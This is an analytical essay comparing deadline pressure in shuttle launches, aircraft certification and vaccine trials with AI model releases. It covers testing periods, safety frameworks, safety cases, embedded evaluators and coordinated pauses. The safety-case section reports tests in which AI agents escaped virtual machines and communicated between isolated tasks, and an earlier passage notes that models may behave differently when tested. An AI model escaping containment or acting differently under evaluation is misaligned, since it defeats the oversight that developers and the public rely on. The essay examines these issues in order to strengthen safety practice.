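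Trials with two months of follow-up couldn't reveal every side effect. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, so by the rule of three, a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to about one person in 7,000. Doctors discovered only after millions of vaccinations that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. In April 2021, US officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million recipients. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one case.

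Waiting until a trial could detect such a rare effect would have been a serious wrongful delay, because more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in December 2020. The agency accepted that some harms would appear only once vaccination began, and relied on a reporting system that could find them. AI companies can overlap stages in the same way, for example by writing tests and recruiting testers before a model is finished. But they can't yet run comparable trials, because no test of catastrophic misuse produces close to 170 cases to count.

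### From launch pads to AI releases

Managers treated missing data as reassuring in both shuttle accidents. An AI developer does something similar if it is reassured because an unfinished test found no problems. Apollo Research ran out of time to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. That doesn't mean the model was dangerous, but a developer learns less from an unfinished test than from a completed one with a good result, and a reader of a summary may not be able to tell the two apart.

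In three cases, information also failed to reach the people who had the authority to stop, and nobody who had it felt obliged to pass it on. Thiokol's engineers convinced their own vice president, but the programme manager never heard about it. One part of the aviation regulator knew of the change to MCAS, but another did not. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board learned of the Bing trial in India only after it had begun.

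AI launch dates are more like the date for Node 2, which managers chose, than the one for Jupiter, which depended on the positions of the planets. A company can move a May launch to June, but it would lose some sales or give a rival a head start. The staff who have to meet the date may still treat it as fixed, especially if invitations to the launch event have gone out.

The technologies differ in ways that mostly make the AI decision harder. Engineers could have put an O-ring in a freezer and measured how quickly it recovered its shape, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. A shuttle also fails in public within minutes or days, and leaves wreckage that shows why. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may go unnoticed for months, and investigators may never establish how much the model helped. However, an AI company can release a model in stages, which is not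 possible with a shuttle launch.

The people who decide whether to release an AI model also have different interests from NASA's managers. Those managers knew the astronauts, and NASA lost its spacecraft and its reputation when they died. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no connection with the company that released it. Boeing is the closer comparison, because it sold the product, competed with a rival, and did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.

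### Hindsight and the launches that went well

People who read about Boisjoly's warning today already know that he was right. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as worse if the patient died. Readers of an accident report are therefore likely to think the danger was more obvious, and the managers more careless, than they would have thought before the accident.

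Investigations also start from accidents, so they can't show how often the same behaviour ends well. Columbia's last mission was the shuttle's 113th. If 100 of those flights had taken place under heavy schedule pressure, and the pressure had no effect on safety, there would still be a 78% chance that both the Challenger and Columbia accidents happened on flights under pressure. Finding out whether pressure matters would require comparing the accident rates of hurried and unhurried flights, and two accidents are too few for that. Judging from accidents alone repeats the mistake that Marshall and Thiokol made when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings.

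Witnesses disagreed about how unusual the Challenger call had been. Boisjoly and Lund said that NASA had never before made them prove a flight unsafe. Hardy testified that the call was much like many earlier discussions of flight readiness. If Hardy was right, NASA had argued with its contractors in this way before many successful launches, so such an argument was a poor warning of disaster. Notes from the earlier calls could have shown who was right, but the commission concentrated on the Challenger flight.

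The successes have the same weakness as evidence. The vaccines are famous because they worked, while a drug company that overlaps its trials and whose product fails gets much less attention. A fair comparison would need a list of hurried projects compiled before their outcomes were known.

Accident investigations are better at showing how pressure can affect a decision than how often it does. The call on 27 January shows that a manager can abandon his engineers' advice within half an hour without noticing that he has started to ask a different question. It took sworn testimony from people at both ends of the call to establish this, and a database of launches would not have revealed it. Public accounts of AI releases come mostly from companies' own reviews, anonymous employees and witnesses in one lawsuit, so it is much harder to tell whether something similar has happened in those releases.

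## Rules meant to protect release decisions from deadlines

A rule gives little protection from a deadline if the people trying to meet the deadline can waive the rule. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center waived their own restriction on shuttle launches six times in a row. Most rules on AI releases have the same weakness, because the company's own leaders are trying to meet the deadline and can waive the rules.

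### A minimum time for testing

The simplest way to prevent rushed testing is to require more time for it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes closest to doing this. Companies that sign the code promise to give testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate length for most large-scale risks and most kinds of test.

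A company can comply with a test shorter than the 20 days if the risk and the method need less time, and the company makes that judgement itself. It must also give outside testers adequate time, but it can do without them if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to count the missing tests as added uncertainty, unlike the shuttle managers, who treated missing data as reassuring.

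The code is also voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The experts who led the drafting made the same point in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can choose another way to do so. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign.

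There is little sign that the 20-day figure has led to longer testing by outsiders, since the testing times recorded in days are still shorter than that. This doesn't prove that any company broke the code, because the companies' own staff may have had longer. The best evidence that extra time helps comes from drug review. First-round approvals rose after the FDA added two months to its reviews, though the agency changed other things at the same time.

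In the earlier invented example, where each week of delay causes a loss of 1, three weeks of testing is best, and a minimum of twenty business days (four weeks) raises the total loss only from 4.25 to 4.63. If the developer would otherwise stop after one week for fear of a rival, the total loss would be 6, so the minimum is well worth having. But if each week of delay causes a loss of 3, the minimum raises the total from 8 to 12.63. A fixed period therefore works best where companies lose much more by waiting than society does, and it causes wrongful delay where everyone loses a lot by waiting.

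The code sets firmer time limits for reporting accidents. Except in unusual circumstances, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It must also analyse the root cause. These reports come too late to affect the decision to release that model, but they could give regulators some of the same kind of evidence about AI that accident investigators have had about aircraft.

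### Promises made in advance

A capability threshold is meant to settle the release decision before anyone knows which model it will stop or how much money the launch would make. Once a model crosses the threshold, nobody has to argue from scratch that caution is worth a delay. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards are insufficient. Companies can also update these policies as they learn more.

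This approach deals with two problems: how much companies lose by delaying, and the temptation to interpret evidence in favour of launching. The best evidence that it can work is OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, when a rule the company had written years earlier required stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI was already rewriting its rules by 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had good reason to, since the breach had exposed gaps. But outsiders need to compare the old and new versions to tell whether a company has repaired its rules or weakened them, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December.

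OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, the day before the company released o3. When OpenAI announced it, the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

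The clause has some logic, because if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, restricting a similar one prevents less harm and still inconveniences legitimate users. But critics saw it as giving in to competition. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

The conditions address part of that criticism, but OpenAI's leaders judge for themselves whether the company has met them. The promise to stay "more protective" is also weak if it means more protective than the rival, because a company can be more careful than a reckless competitor and still not be careful enough. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could lower its safeguards a little in response to another.

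Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

The headline proved premature, since OpenAI paused training twice that year and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. But the revised promise applies mainly when a company would lose little by pausing, so it no longer restrains a company with a rival close behind, which has the most reason to cut testing short. The old pledge did cover that situation, but only until keeping it seemed to require too great a sacrifice.

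A law can make it harder to abandon such promises quietly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still drop a promise by rewriting the framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply with both this law and the EU's rules.

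### Proof before proceeding

Thiokol's managers reversed their advice on Challenger after they began trying to prove that the motor would fail. A safety case puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

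A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones that it can test, such as that the model cannot escape its virtual machine, and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests that could supply such evidence. In these tests, the company's agents escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Any of these results would have defeated the claim until engineers fixed the fault.

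As in patent examination, the burden of proof determines what happens when time runs out. A company that needs a complete safety case before releasing a model must wait if a test is unfinished. Under such a rule, Apollo's incomplete assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 might have delayed that model's release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes the arguments harder to make precise than in aviation or nuclear power.

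*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes several of the procedure's safeguards against a hurried decision. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The run that reached a public chatbot in September might have ended much sooner with an automatic stop.

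The dissenting report could help with the problem Bowman's groups had, in which a fact known to only one person never reaches the discussion. The vetoes will delay some safe runs. If three reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe run, at least one will stop it about 14% of the time. A dangerous run would go ahead only if all three missed the danger, but this is more likely than it would be if their mistakes were independent, because they read the same documents and work for the same company.

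A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because the team that writes the safety case also wants the run to continue.

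By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear which decisions anyone above the research and safety staff must examine. In September, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

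### Giving outsiders a role

Company leaders can override staff warnings as well as rules. According to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all such reports seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

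This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI company put its schedule ahead of a safety warning, though it comes from anonymous employees and messages that the public hasn't seen. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn and blamed the rush from one launch to the next. He thinks the company's culture is more of a problem than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

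Staff may also fear losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up, while OpenAI denied punishing them for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI's accusation included passing information to an outside review group without following the proper procedure, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence, but the case shows why authorised access for reviewers matters.

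Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a company with access close to that of its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing supports its argument.

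Anthropic opened its offices to METR in October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, gives the terms for METR and for SecureBio, which has a more limited role. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo.

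| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto by Anthropic; it can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly | CNA |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval | CNA |
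| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules matter for release decisions because, as with the Challenger call, a company's files may not record why somebody changed their mind.

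Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues they fall short of that promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the material it needs for a particular assessment. One of METR's assessments, for example, covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run. An evaluator with a fixed assignment may miss a danger that nobody thought to include in it.

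Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about the number of evaluators is fair.

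The announced terms give evaluators information and a right to publish, but no power to stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI found a gap in the company's monitoring, which is some evidence that deep access uncovers faults. It is too early to know whether a bad finding would delay a release. Embedded evaluators should cause less delay than a fixed testing period because they can work while training continues, but they create a greater risk that company secrets will leak.

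These reviewers still have little public authority behind them. In September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

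State law gives auditors a limited role. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The law that replaced it requires these developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules and would support state bills until Congress acted. Auditors with legal backing would be harder for a company to dismiss before a launch, but the company could still overrule them unless the law also set out how to handle disagreements.

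### Slowing down together

None of these measures removes the fear that a rival will release first. Only an agreement among rivals can do that, and it works best if everyone joins. A partial agreement lets the careful companies build better models, but it also rewards a company that refuses to join. In the earlier model of a race, suppose a developer has two equally fast rivals that together finish at a rate of 0.5 a month. Without an agreement, the developer does best to stop after 1.1 months, at a quality of 0.67. If one rival agrees to stand aside, the best stopping time rises to 1.6 months and quality to 0.80, but the other rival's chance of finishing first rises from 21% to 33%.

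OpenAI proposed a broader arrangement around the beginning of December. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies would not suffer commercially. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that people could monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

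OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better. Companies could measure this cheaply and early, but to compare scores they would have to use the same unseen text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions, which GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble doing.

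The companies would need someone to check the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, Mowshowitz reported. OpenAI has also called for international standards covering both open and closed models, partly to solve what it calls collective action problems (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Neither the body nor the international standards were in operation by early December. The Trump administration and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed slowing down, according to Mediafax, so at least one large developer might stay outside an agreement.

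Coordinated delay can also do more harm to users than one company's pause. If only OpenAI waits, its customers can buy a similar model from Anthropic, but if every developer waits, they have no substitute. Companies that agree to release later are restricting what they sell, which competition authorities normally treat with suspicion. A standard that every developer can meet by showing good safeguards is easier to defend than an agreement to wait, as long as the largest companies don't write it so that only they can afford to comply.

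Rivals could start with a smaller commitment. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another company caught up. Such an offer needs no treaty, because each side can see whether the other has launched. The pause would have lasted seven weeks at most, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The offer also covers only public releases, so a company can keep training and using a more capable model in private while its rival waits.
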